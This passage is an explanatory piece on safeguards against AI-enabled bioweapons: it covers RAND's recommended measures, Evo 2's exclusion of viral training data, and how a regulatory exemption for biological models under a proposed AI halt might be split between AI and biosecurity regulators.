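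Other safeguards could apply earlier. A RAND report recommends nine measures, including protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that practical safeguards remain underdeveloped, even though researchers have studied the risks extensively.

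An exemption would therefore need two kinds of regulator, because neither could do the other's job well. An AI regulator could check how much computing power a model used and whether it was trained on general text. Biosecurity officials would have to decide which biological data it could use and who could have access to the model. Companies would also argue over borderline models.

Yudkowsky said he would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated a halt. Dropping it would not stop embryo research, since laboratories could keep using existing models to design gene editors, but they would have to wait for better models.
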